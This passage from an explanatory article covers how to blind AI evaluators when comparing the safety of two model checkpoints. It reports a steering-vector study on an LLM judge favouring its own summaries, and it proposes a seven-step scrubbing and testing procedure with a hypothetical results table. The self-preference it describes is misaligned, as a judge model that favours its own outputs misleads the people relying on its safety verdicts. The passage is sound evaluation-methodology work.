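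This doubles the cost and addresses only the stated label. The style of the transcript still identifies its source, and an evaluator that notices a mismatch between the style and the label may stop believing the labels. Labels can also affect some texts more than others, as Popov found with filenames, and then the effects don't fully cancel. The evaluator also learns from the labels that there are two conditions, which it might not otherwise have known.

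**Changing the evaluator's activations** is the most experimental option. *Breaking the Mirror* (Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) used steering vectors, which are sets of numbers added to a model's activations to make a behavior more or less likely. The judge, Llama 3.1 8B, compared its own summaries of news articles with GPT-3.5's. Three other models voted on which summary was better, so the researchers could tell a justified choice from a biased one.

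They made one kind of vector by averaging the difference between the judge's activations in unbiased and biased verdicts, and another by searching for numbers that made the unbiased verdict more likely. They also tried ordinary fine-tuning. The table shows the share of verdicts that each method reversed, with authorship hidden from the judge when the researchers made the two vectors. An ideal method would score 100% in the first column of numbers and 0% in the other two:

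| Method | Biased choice of own summary | Justified choice of own summary | Correct choice of GPT-3.5's summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering, averaged difference | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Steering, search | 97% | 47% | 50% |
| Fine-tuning | 49% | 11% | 8% |

The vector found by search corrected 97% of the biased choices, but it also spoiled nearly half of the justified ones. If a judge chose its own summary 100 times and 80 of those choices were justified, the vector would correct about 19 of the 20 biased choices and spoil about 38 of the justified ones. Fine-tuning would correct about 10 and spoil about 9. Reminding the judge about self-preference corrected none of the biased choices.

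These results come from one small judge and one kind of text, and newer methods may be more selective. *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (Li, Wang and Ma, 2026) proposes FinCAD, a method for finance that requires no retraining. It finds a prompt that brings out a model's memories of past market outcomes, then uses that prompt to suppress those memories while the model answers. An evaluator's expectation that safety training works is vaguer than the memory of a stock price and may be harder to isolate. Steering, like probing, requires access to the evaluator's internals.

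### A procedure for checkpoints A and B

For the comparison of A and B, the developer could combine these safeguards as follows:

1. **Prevent cues before the runs begin.** Use the same harness version and settings for both checkpoints, and alternate between A and B over the same days. Dates and version numbers then reveal nothing about the condition, and nobody has to remove them.
2. **Protect the originals.** Store the 200 raw transcripts where nobody can change them, and make copies with random names. Keep the list of names away from the evaluator.
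3. **Check the raw files.** An unblinded agent looks for incomplete runs, answers from the wrong model and signs of tampering. If A's run on a prompt fails for technical reasons, repeat that prompt for both checkpoints, so that the groups stay the same size.
4. **Scrub the copies.** Have a language model mark names, paths and identifiers, and have a program check that each marked passage really occurs in the original before replacing it. Use a placeholder that preserves the type of information, such as "[protected file]". Leave refusals, hedges and tone alone.
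5. **Score each copy in a separate call.** Leave the purpose of the study out of the prompt, along with any labeled transcripts from either checkpoint. If the budget allows, add an evaluator from another developer and report its scores separately.
6. **Test the blind.** Run the guess test after the last score, and train a classifier on the scrubbed copies. Dietrich's classifier came close to its best accuracy with about 440 texts from five sources, or 88 per source, so 100 transcripts per checkpoint may be enough to detect a strong fingerprint.
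7. **Measure what the scrubbing destroyed.** Add 20 transcripts with known violations, half of them based on A's runs and half on B's, and see how many the evaluator catches at each level of scrubbing.

The last step makes up for the lack of a true outcome like the credit downgrades. Here is a hypothetical result:

| What the evaluator sees | B's apparent advantage | Known violations caught |
|---|---|---|
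| Raw transcript | 0.50 | 19 of 20 |
| Scrubbed copy | 0.30 | 19 of 20 |
| Scrubbed and paraphrased | 0.27 | 17 of 20 |
| Extracted form | 0.10 | 11 of 20 |

Scrubbing reduced B's advantage by 0.2 points without hiding any of the known violations, so the lost 0.2 was probably bias. The extracted form reduced it by another 0.2, but the evaluator also missed nearly half the violations, so the form probably removed real evidence. The effect of the paraphrase is hard to judge because a difference of two violations could easily be chance.

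The developer should choose the scrubbed copy as the main result before seeing any of these numbers. Otherwise it could pick whichever row makes B look safest.
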